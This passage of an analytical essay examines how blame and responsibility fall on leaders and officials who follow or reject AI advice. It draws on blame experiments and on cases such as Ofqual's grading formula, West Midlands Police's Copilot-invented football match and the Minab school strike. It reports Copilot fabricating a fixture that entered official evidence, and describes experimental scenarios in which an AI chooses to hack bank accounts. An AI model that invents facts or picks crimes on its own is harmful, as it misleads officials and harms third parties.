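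People seem to feel that human advisers share responsibility for a decision more than algorithms do, which is separate from how much the advice sways them. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* asked 806 people to imagine medical or financial decisions. Participants considered human advisers more responsible than algorithms, and this affected which adviser they chose. Some also read a disclaimer that the adviser bore no responsibility. It lowered their ratings of human advisers more than those of algorithms, apparently because they had expected algorithms to bear less responsibility to begin with.

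In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to imagine processing bank loans with a human colleague or an AI system. In the scenario, an audit then found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants, but didn't identify which member had caused the error. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between themselves and their partner. In three experiments, they assigned themselves 7 to 10 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI. In the first, they assigned themselves an average of 47.8 points with an AI and 40.8 with a colleague.

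Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People think an AI works within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one who could have acted differently. In an experiment about another employee's mistake, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that outside observers likewise see a decision-maker as less responsible after following human advice than after following AI advice.

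The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the Belgian experiment. Salatino and colleagues compared officers who had AI support with the same officers deciding alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. People could feel a little less responsible with an AI than alone, and less responsible still with a human colleague. The numbers can't be combined to prove this, because the scales differ and the bank teams shared a task rather than giving and taking advice.

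A leader's sense of responsibility depends largely on whether the AI replaces human advisers or joins them. A president who asks a chatbot instead of calling the defence minister may feel more responsible, because the minister no longer shares the decision. If the minister, the generals and the chatbot all recommend the strike, the chatbot joins a group in which each person may already feel that the others have settled the matter. These experiments did not test the second case, which is probably more common in a functioning government.

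### Alone with the choice

A defence minister who recommends a disastrous strike may lose office over it, and can share the guilt with the president because they were both wrong. A language model can do neither. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) connects this inability to bear responsibility with the loneliness of people who rely on a model's advice. A leader could receive a great deal of such advice and still have nobody to share the guilt with.

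*Irresponsible Counselors* also doubts that people accept this position consistently. Users may say they are clearly responsible because they made the final decision, yet often feel able to pass part of the responsibility to the system or its designers. In a single crisis, a president might feel alone with the decision before giving the order and less alone after people have died.

A leader who felt responsible for a decision would not necessarily check the AI's advice more carefully. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted responsibility. Yet the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay alert enough to take over, and their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to do so. Automation bias could affect a conscientious president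 in the same way, since a president can feel responsible for a decision without knowing which part of a briefing is wrong.

### From volunteers to heads of government

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, cadets and online volunteers, and none was a head of government. The cadets who worked with robots were 19 years old on average. The die-rollers could gain at most a few cents per lie, and no participant in the drone experiments could kill anyone. Real deaths might make it more tempting to share the guilt with a machine, or might make sharing it impossible, particularly for someone who has announced the attack on television and will meet the families. Leaders are also used to taking advice and expect to defend their decisions publicly, whereas most participants gave their ratings privately.

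Participants also knew when a machine was involved. Leaders often won't know this if the model's work reaches them through a staff paper or an intelligence report. A president who believes an aide wrote the recommendation will feel as responsible as people do after human advice, and in the bank experiments people took less of the responsibility when their partner was human than when it was a machine.

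## Whether the public blames a leader less for following a machine

A leader's sense of responsibility is private, but public blame can end a career, and the prospect of it can influence decisions. A president who expects more blame for rejecting a machine's advice than for following it has a reason to follow it even when the advice looks wrong.

Experiments on observers suggest that following a machine's advice reduces the blame a decision-maker receives only slightly, if at all, and about as much as following a person's advice does. Some also find that observers judge people more harshly for rejecting advice that turned out to be right. Most of this research concerns money, medicine or the courts, and none of the experiments below involves a head of government who started a war.

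### Paying to punish

In most studies of blame, participants only state an opinion. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* measured how much people would pay to punish someone. First, 60 participants chose whether to keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some had read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that urged one choice or the other. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. Each judge had 70 points, convertible into money, and could spend up to 20 on punishment. Each point spent took three from the person punished.

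On average, judges spent 5.41 points punishing someone who chose selfishly without advice. They spent 4.34 points, about a fifth less, if the person had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.12 points, about an eighth more, if the person had ignored advice to be generous. These effects are small compared with the differences among the judges, about a quarter of whom never punished anyone.

Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made almost no difference. Judges spent 4.33 points punishing selfish people who had followed selfish advice from an AI, and 4.35 when the advice came from a person. For selfish people who had ignored generous advice, they spent 6.03 and 6.21 points. The sample was large enough that a one-point difference would very probably have shown up.

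The judges assigned only about 2 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, to people who had followed an AI, and they did not punish them more. The wording of the questions may explain this, because the judges had to divide responsibility between adviser and decision-maker but could punish only the decision-maker.

One odd result suggests that people dislike it when someone rejects advice, whatever the advice is. The judges spent slightly more points on punishing generous people who had ignored a human adviser's selfish advice (2.24) than generous people who had received no advice (1.92). The penalty for ignoring advice was larger when the person chose selfishly.

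The participants who kept the 100 points knew that the charity would get nothing. The advice gave them encouragement but no new facts. They resemble a leader who asks a chatbot whether to do something plainly wrong and is pleased with the answer. They are less like the island president, who attacked a rescue fleet because of a false assessment.

### A judge, an algorithm and a death

The closest experiment on factual misjudgement by a public official involves an American judge. Respondents read that the judge gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others the judge had a recommendation from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed advice to grant probation or went against advice to imprison the driver. Respondents then rated how much they blamed the judge, from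 1 to 10.

Respondents in the first two national samples, 2,765 people in total, blamed the judge slightly more when the judge had received advice. Following the algorithm raised the average blame rating by 9% of the scale, and rejecting it raised the rating by about 6%. The effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Advice from the probation officer had about the same effect as advice from the algorithm. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not lower the blame they put on the judge.

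A third sample of 1,423 people, in March 2022, showed differences in the same direction, but they were too small to be statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm made no real difference to how much people blamed a judge, whether the judge followed it or rejected it.

In the third survey, respondents tended to think that a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgement, and this view statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the small rise in blame. One comment read, "They hold the office". When the judge had rejected the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more than those with the least. Voters may therefore differ widely in how much they blame a president who ignores a machine's warning.

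*The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* used scenarios in which decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and health care appeared to be biased. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be fairly inaccurate in these areas. The reduction was about as large as when a human adviser had contributed.

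Differences in the kind of wrongdoing may explain the conflict. When a manager's hiring decisions look biased, observers wonder about the manager's motives. If the manager followed an algorithm, they may conclude that the manager simply trusted a flawed tool. Nobody suspects the judge of wanting a pedestrian to die, so the use of an algorithm doesn't remove any suspicion about the judge's motives. If this conjecture is right, AI advice would help a leader most when the public suspects a bad motive, such as starting a war to win an election, and less when the leader made an honest mistake.

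### When the machine chooses the means

Observers also care about how much the machine decided. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the human's blame and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

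In an experiment with about 160 participants, the division of blame depended on whether the user or the AI had chosen the crime. When the user told the AI to hack accounts, participants gave the user an average of 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose hacking, the user received 50 and the AI 74. When the AI also chose the goal, the user's blame was almost unchanged at 49.

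A further experiment swapped the roles, which makes it more relevant to advice. An AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did it. Participants gave the person about 87 points of blame and the AI about 57. In another version, the AI only told the person to make money, and the person chose hacking. The person then received about 94 points and the AI about 25. So the AI was blamed much more when it proposed the crime, but the person was blamed only about 7 points less.

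The public might therefore blame an AI adviser heavily for a disastrous recommendation without forgiving the president who followed it. The analogy is limited, though, because anyone can see that hacking bank accounts is wrong, whereas the island president had a plausible warning and little time. People may be more forgiving of someone misled by a machine than of someone who followed its suggestion to commit a crime.

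Another human's involvement can reduce the blame on the user. Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results before releasing the AI. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the theft, and they rated the user lower than before, especially when the user had only asked for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A president who wants to shift blame might therefore do better to blame the company that built the model than the model itself.

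The military evidence also concerns the machine's autonomy. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on the use of force with a representative American sample. The more autonomous the system was, the less respondents blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. Autonomy had little effect on how reliable they thought the system was, so the reduced blame probably did not come from a belief that the operator had chosen a better tool.

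An AI adviser has little autonomy in this sense, because the leader still gives the order. The results would apply better to a leader who only supervised an automated defence. They also concern the operator, who is fairly junior. With greater autonomy, the public could blame the operator less but blame the president more for putting the system into service, which would leave the president worse off.

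Other military surveys measure support for weapons, not blame. Someone can approve of a weapon before a war and still want a president to resign over what it did. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that most of these experiments use American respondents and that many describe "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

### Overruling a machine that was right

Studies of doctors provide the best evidence on what happens when someone rejects a machine's advice, because researchers can ask ordinary people to act as jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose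 five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment always harmed the patient.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Unusual dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

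When the AI recommended the standard dose, people judged a doctor who rejected the advice far less favorably than one who accepted it (Cohen's d = 1.14). But the doctor who rejected it had also given an unusual dose, which people may have disliked regardless of what the AI advised.

It is fairer to compare doctors who gave the same dose. Those who gave the standard dose were rated 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the other one. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87. Agreeing with the AI improved the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, even though the patient suffered the same harm. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one improved it by only 0.68.

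In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries decide for themselves. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a standard recommendation than to reject it, but none saw a clear difference in reasonableness between accepting and rejecting an unusual one.

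The benefit of agreeing with the AI was much smaller this time. Among the Americans, it was 0.42 points for a doctor who gave the same dose, about a third of the 2020 figure. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as doctors used AI more. The later result doesn't support this, although the two surveys had different participants and their instructions weren't identical. A survey from 2023 also can't show how people would judge a doctor who overruled one of today's much more capable models.

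Tobia and colleagues describe the rejected advice in the chemotherapy case as correct, but the harm shows only that the chosen dose turned out badly. The other dose might have been just as harmful. The same uncertainty usually follows a war, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the leader had followed the machine's advice.

Radiology avoids this problem because a brain bleed is either present or not. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people judged two lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether an AI had helped, what it had found and whether the version gave the AI's error rate.

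In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story involved no AI. That share was 50% when the AI missed the bleed too, and almost 75% when the AI found the bleed but the radiologist did not. Most of the gap between the two AI versions came from a penalty for overruling a correct AI, since agreeing with a wrong one helped the radiologist only slightly compared with having no AI.

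Telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong helped the defence. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew the error rate. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise think of AI as magic. A president who ignored a model's warning of an invasion might likewise find the decision easier to defend if the model had often mistaken rescue fleets for invasions and the president could show this.

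How the radiologist uses the AI also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* presented 282 participants with another malpractice case, in which, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. Participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, once without the AI and once with its result, than if the radiologist had read it only once. A leader who formed a view before consulting the model and then reconsidered it might look similarly careful. But a doctor can look at a scan twice in a few minutes, whereas a leader may have no independent way to examine an intelligence assessment.

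### Why the radiologist pays and the judge does not

The medical experiments found a penalty for overruling a machine, while the judge experiment did not find one specific to machines or to disagreement. The type of advice is a likely reason. The radiologist's AI detected something already there, and missing it looks like a lapse. The sentencing algorithm predicted what a person would do and recommended a punishment. People expect a judge to weigh such a recommendation against other considerations, so rejecting it looks more like a normal part of the job.

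The questions also differed. Mock jurors had to decide whether a doctor met a professional standard, and a matching recommendation from a respected tool is some evidence that the doctor did. Respondents in the judge experiment said how much they blamed someone, and anger about the death could more easily affect that answer. The chemotherapy experiments show that accepting the AI's advice is safer for a doctor than rejecting it. But they had no version without an AI, so they can't show whether accepting the advice protects the doctor, rejecting it harms the doctor, or both.

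Leaders receive both types of advice. A model that reports a missile launch from sensor data is like the radiologist's AI, and a president who ignored a correct warning would probably be blamed heavily. A recommendation to strike the lead ship is more like the sentencing algorithm's advice, because it involves a prediction about an adversary and a judgement about which risks and deaths are acceptable. Voters may well think they elected the president to make that kind of decision, even if it means refusing the recommendation.

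### The arithmetic of expected blame

Even a modest penalty for disagreement could lead a self-interested leader to make a worse decision. Suppose a leader wants only to minimise blame. Let q be the chance of a bad outcome and B the blame it would bring, with the letter F for following the machine and R for rejecting it. The expected blame is the chance multiplied by the amount, so the leader follows the machine if

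q_F × B_F < q_R × B_R.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that following the advice carries a 0.30 chance of disaster and rejecting it a 0.20 chance. If a disaster happens, the leader's blame is 5 after following the advice and 9 after rejecting it. Expected blame is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 for following and 0.20 × 9 = 1.8 for rejecting. A leader who wants to minimize expected blame therefore follows the machine, even though this makes a disaster 50% more likely.

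The inequality can also be written as B_R / B_F > q_F / q_R. In the example, rejection brings 1.8 times as much blame, while following is 1.5 times as risky. A leader of this kind accepts the extra risk of following as long as the blame ratio exceeds the risk ratio.

The experiments give a rough idea of whether such a blame ratio is realistic. In the brain-bleed case, almost 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI, compared with 50% when the radiologist had agreed with a mistaken one. With these invented risks, that ratio of about 1.5 would leave the leader nearly indifferent. In the judge experiment, the ratio was close to 1. A leader facing equal blame of 5 for either mistake would expect blame of 1.5 from following the advice and 1.0 from rejecting it, and would choose the safer course of rejecting it.

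Tobia and colleagues make a related point about doctors. Their experiment measured how people judge a doctor after harm occurs, but a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the harm is. A doctor who is confident that the advice is wrong may still be safer rejecting it. In the example, if rejecting the machine's advice reduced the chance of disaster to 0.10, the expected blame would be 0.9, and even the penalty of 9 would not make following the advice attractive.

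The public often notices one kind of error more than the other, but the calculation assumes it notices both equally. Everyone can see the result if a president refuses to strike and the enemy lands, but nobody may ever find out if a president strikes a fleet that would have turned back. The judge experiment had the same limitation, since respondents saw a release that went wrong but could not have seen what an imprisoned driver would have done if free. A leader may therefore fear rejecting a recommendation to strike more than rejecting one to wait.

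It is also uncertain how many decision-makers think in these terms. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists reported concern about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Lawsuits are a familiar risk in their profession. This shows that some professionals notice the incentive, but not that it changes their diagnoses. A head of government in a crisis has many other things to fear, including the disaster itself.

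### When nobody knows what the machine said

Participants in all these experiments knew what had happened, and in the studies of advice they also knew what the adviser had recommended. But after a secret decision on war, the public may not know that the leader consulted a machine, in which case they cannot blame the leader for ignoring it.

Secrecy can change the leader's incentive in this example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader would receive 6 units of blame for a disaster if the AI's advice stayed secret. Let p be the chance that the advice becomes public. The average blame after a disaster is then 6 − p if the leader followed the advice and 6 + 3p if the leader rejected it. If disclosure is certain, these are the original 5 and 9. If the chance of disclosure is one-half, they are 5.5 and 7.5. After accounting for the chance of disaster, expected blame is then 1.65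 for following the advice and 1.50 for rejecting it, so the leader takes the safer course and rejects it. With these numbers, following the advice brings less expected blame only if the chance of disclosure is above two-thirds.

Leaders also have some control over disclosure. A leader who could publish the advice when it helped and conceal it otherwise would expect blame of 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 from following the advice and 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 from rejecting it, and would again choose the safer course. Secrecy can thus improve the decision by freeing the leader from pressure to obey a machine. But it also misleads the public, which hears about AI advice only when the advice provides an excuse, and this makes the leader harder to judge. Aides and rival agencies can break the secrecy by leaking advice that the leader ignored.

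People would probably judge differently outside a survey. Participants read a short, undisputed account about a stranger and answered within minutes. Voters judge a president they already like or dislike, after the government, its opponents and the press have argued for months about what the machine's advice was and whether anyone should have believed it. Even in a malpractice trial, as Tobia and colleagues point out, jurors would normally hear experts argue for and against taking the AI's advice.

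Blame may also have little effect on how people vote. In the first two samples of the judge experiment, the small increase in blame had no detectable effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge, even though a pedestrian had died and they had read almost nothing else about the judge's record. Voters have many other things to consider about a president, so the decision to follow or reject a machine would have to provoke a much stronger reaction to lose the president an election.

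## How officials have blamed machines, and where the blame landed

Real officials help write the account of what went wrong, often before anyone else has the facts, whereas volunteers in blame experiments read a settled one. In a 1986 article, *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians generally care more about escaping blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2011) adds that blame depends on people believing both that someone suffered an avoidable harm and that a particular person or body was responsible for it.

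### How officials avoid blame

The quickest way to weaken either belief is to change the story. The island president could say that the model misread the ships, which shifts responsibility away from the president, or that the best system available had predicted a landing, which makes the deaths seem unavoidable. Pleading bad luck is more dignified than blaming the software, and it may be true. An AI adviser makes both stories easier to tell because its written output sounds authoritative and the president can quote it selectively. There is also no risk that it will contradict the president at a hearing, as a dismissed intelligence chief might. A government can also hold back a damaging report until after an election.

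Officials can also change who formally decides. Ministers have long handed unpopular decisions to regulators, contractors and local authorities, hoping the blame would go with them. An AI adviser is of limited use here, since the human keeps the authority. But a company built the model and some office approved it, and a leader can blame either. The bank-hacking experiments suggest that blaming the company might work. The leader risks giving up some control over the decision and being blamed by voters anyway.

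A more thorough method is to choose a procedure that decides automatically. Weaver studied legislatures that link pensions to prices, so that nobody has to vote for a rise or a cut each year. A government could likewise decide in advance to intercept any ship that a model rates as hostile with more than 90% confidence. The software would then no longer be an adviser, because nobody would weigh its output. Requiring leaders only to consult the model would give them part of the same protection from blame, since a president who complied could say afterwards that they had followed the procedure, though voters could still ask who chose it.

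Officials may use several of these methods in turn. Hood and several colleagues, who studied two failures of British school examinations in the early 2000s, proposed that officials under pressure first deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and accept responsibility only when the denials fail.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also land on a human operator who had little control over the system that failed. Madeleine Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator can absorb blame in a way that protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

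One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes, which were serious. But they had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, largely because the autopilot usually did it, and they had to take over without reliable airspeed readings.

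In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, instead calls automation bias a primary cause, because the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner with the symbol of an Iranian fighter and the crew deferred to it despite contradictory data. An inquiry that stops at the crew's error will probably recommend better training, while one that also examines the display may recommend changing the system and may investigate who approved it.

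A head of government is unlikely to end up in the moral crumple zone, because leaders choose their advisers and can order checks. An operator usually has to work to a deadline with a system that others chose. After a bad decision based on AI advice, the person most exposed to blame may be the aide who pasted a model's answer into a briefing or the analyst who had four minutes to approve it. A president's position is closer to the pilots' when a warning leaves only minutes to respond.

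### Exam grades in August 2020

The British government cancelled school examinations in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that the spread of grades resembled that of earlier years. Ofqual then designed a formula for England. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, the formula mostly ignored the predictions. It estimated the spread of grades each school should receive, mainly from the school's past results, and assigned those grades in the order of the ranking.

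A pupil's grade could therefore depend heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. In very small classes, where past results were a poor guide, Ofqual relied on the teachers' predictions, which were usually more generous. This tended to favour private schools, because they have more small classes.

Ofqual's results for A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places, came out on 13 August. About 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government abandoned the formula and accepted the teachers' grades. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. The next day Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The government announced the same day that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the education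 department, would leave because Johnson wanted new leadership there.

The formula did roughly what the education secretary had asked for, although "mutant" suggests software that had turned into something nobody intended. It was crude and treated many pupils unfairly. If a school's past results limit how many top grades it can receive, some excellent pupils at weak schools will miss out even without a programming error. Ministers had made the contested choice to put consistency between years ahead of fairness to individuals.

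Johnson's remark was an attempt to shift blame by changing the story, but a teachers' union replied that the government had created the disaster itself. Two senior officials were on their way out within two days of each other, while Williamson remained education secretary until a reshuffle in September 2021. The remark cannot explain Collier's resignation, which came first. Ofqual's formal independence probably protected ministers more than anything they said, since the public already had another body to blame.

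Collier and Slater were not moral crumple zones in the strict sense, because both ran large organisations and had some control over what happened. The formula was a statistical rule that produced the grades, not an AI adviser, and hundreds of thousands of families could compare its results with teachers' predictions. The case shows that a leader may naturally blame software for a political choice, and that subordinates can bear the consequences. If a leader had received advice in secret, the public would have much less to compare.

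### The match that never took place

A more recent British case involves a language model. In October 2025 a safety group led by Birmingham's council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa on 6 November. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, which judged the fixture high-risk. The force's evidence included a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham that had never taken place.

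The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, in December and again on 6 January 2026. The force first blamed the false entry on "social media scraping", meaning the automated collection of posts. In January Guildford told the committee that an officer had found the match through a Google search. He also denied that the force had used AI.

Guildford corrected this in a letter dated 12 January. He wrote that he had learned the previous Friday that the entry came from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model. Until then, he said, he had understood that it came from a Google search. The correction reached the committee six days after the January hearing, about three months after the ban, and long after the match.

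On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. She had received a review by the police inspectorate, which found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that the force had looked for material to support a ban it already favoured. Mahmood could not dismiss Guildford, because that power belonged to the local police and crime commissioner. Guildford retired on 16 January.

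Guildford denied that a machine was involved, rather than blaming Copilot, and this damaged him when the truth came out, because Parliament had heard otherwise. He had earlier attributed the mistake to an officer's careless search, but if the letter is accurate, he believed that explanation and was not deliberately shifting blame. Most of the blame still went up to him, as chief constable, which is the reverse of what Elish's concept predicts.

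The match that Copilot invented was only one of several problems, and the inspectorate's findings would have been serious without it, so it would be a mistake to blame Copilot for the chief constable losing his job. The invented match was the easiest problem to remember. The force wanted evidence for a ban and had little reason to check an entry that supported one.

Of the cases in which officials have had to explain a machine's error in public, this is among the closest to a leader's use of an AI adviser. The false statement reached Guildford through his staff. He may well not have known where it came from, yet he ran the organisation that had failed to record the source, and he had assured Parliament about something he had not established. A president could give the same kind of false assurance about an intelligence report. That error would be harder for outsiders to detect, because few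 people outside government can check a claim about a foreign fleet, whereas anyone with a list of football fixtures could disprove the West Ham entry.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during classes. The dispute that followed is about targeting by military staff, not a leader who consulted a chatbot. It is relevant here because people brought AI into the argument over blame almost at once, and because presidents, commanders, analysts and a software company all had reasons to prefer particular versions of events.

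Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths. UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead (168 children and 14 adults), according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

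President Trump's first explanation, given to reporters on 7 March, was that the strike was "done by Iran". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing next to him, said the matter was under investigation. The next day, ProPublica recounts, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

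By then, the military had reason to doubt Trump's version. It assesses the damage from a strike in three stages, and Cohen's sources said the first two, completed within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. Nobody has shown what Trump had heard before he spoke. He may have been deliberately shifting blame or guessing in his own favour.

Critics of the war, meanwhile, suspected that AI was to blame. News reports had said that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the capture of Venezuela's president, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled in public over military uses of AI. The US command also relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other data, can suggest targets and weapons, and uses language models such as Claude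 to summarise documents. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes.

### The old database and the unseen note

By 11 March, *The New York Times* had learned of a preliminary finding that the military had fired on coordinates from an outdated database, which still listed the school as part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Officials considered AI an unlikely cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The building had once belonged to the base. But a wall separated the two by mid-2015, and murals decorated the school's outer walls by 2018, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

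In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published on 18 March, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the base would have been selected as a target well in advance, from a list the US military had compiled over decades. Reviewers should have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have had computer vision software compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this.

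Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search turned up the school. That is plausible, but it assumes someone would have set up the software to make the right search. The headline refers to "humans", but Albergotti's sources pointed specifically to the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, most of whom rank far below the commanders who approve a strike.

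At least one of those analysts noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, so blaming "the analysts" would include the one person known to have got it right. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

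Later reporting placed responsibility higher up the hierarchy. CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. The sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and said the decision directly contributed to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts appeared inside the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If so, the software correctly flagged that the data needed checking and people chose not to check it, which is not automation bias.

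### The review that named AI

In September Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review that remains unpublished. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, retells the review's findings. Officials involved in the review attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Staff had used Maven to cut the time it took to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

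Erfan's headline is misleading. The review named AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon itself did not publicly blame anyone. Its spokesperson said only that the investigation was continuing. "Overreliance" is also a criticism of the people who relied on the system and those who set the pace.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck intelligence for errors human reviewers have missed. Adding them is weak evidence of fault, because a company may sensibly add a safeguard it had no earlier duty to provide, but it does show that the check was technically possible within months.

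The staff cuts make it harder to tell how much AI contributed to the failure. Before the war, Hegseth's department had removed about 90% of the personnel who worked on preventing civilian harm, by former employees' estimates, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work while losing most of its staff. When an organisation removes the people who check and keeps the software, somebody has decided that the software is enough, and an account that mentions only the software omits that decision.

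### Three claims about AI at Minab

People who argue about AI's part in the strike often conflate three claims. Each claim needs different evidence and can be true or false independently of the others.

No published account shows that AI caused the error by inventing the target or mistaking a school for a base. People had classified the building as military years earlier, and their mistake stayed in the database. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that AI helped the old mistake go uncorrected. Maven allowed a much faster campaign, and some staff may have assumed that it was checking what they no longer had time to check. But this claim rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished review. It is also somewhat at odds with CNN's account of ignored warnings, though they could both be true if the software warned about old data in general but found nothing wrong with the entry for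 Minab. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, particularly since Airwars reports that the military says it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on AI.

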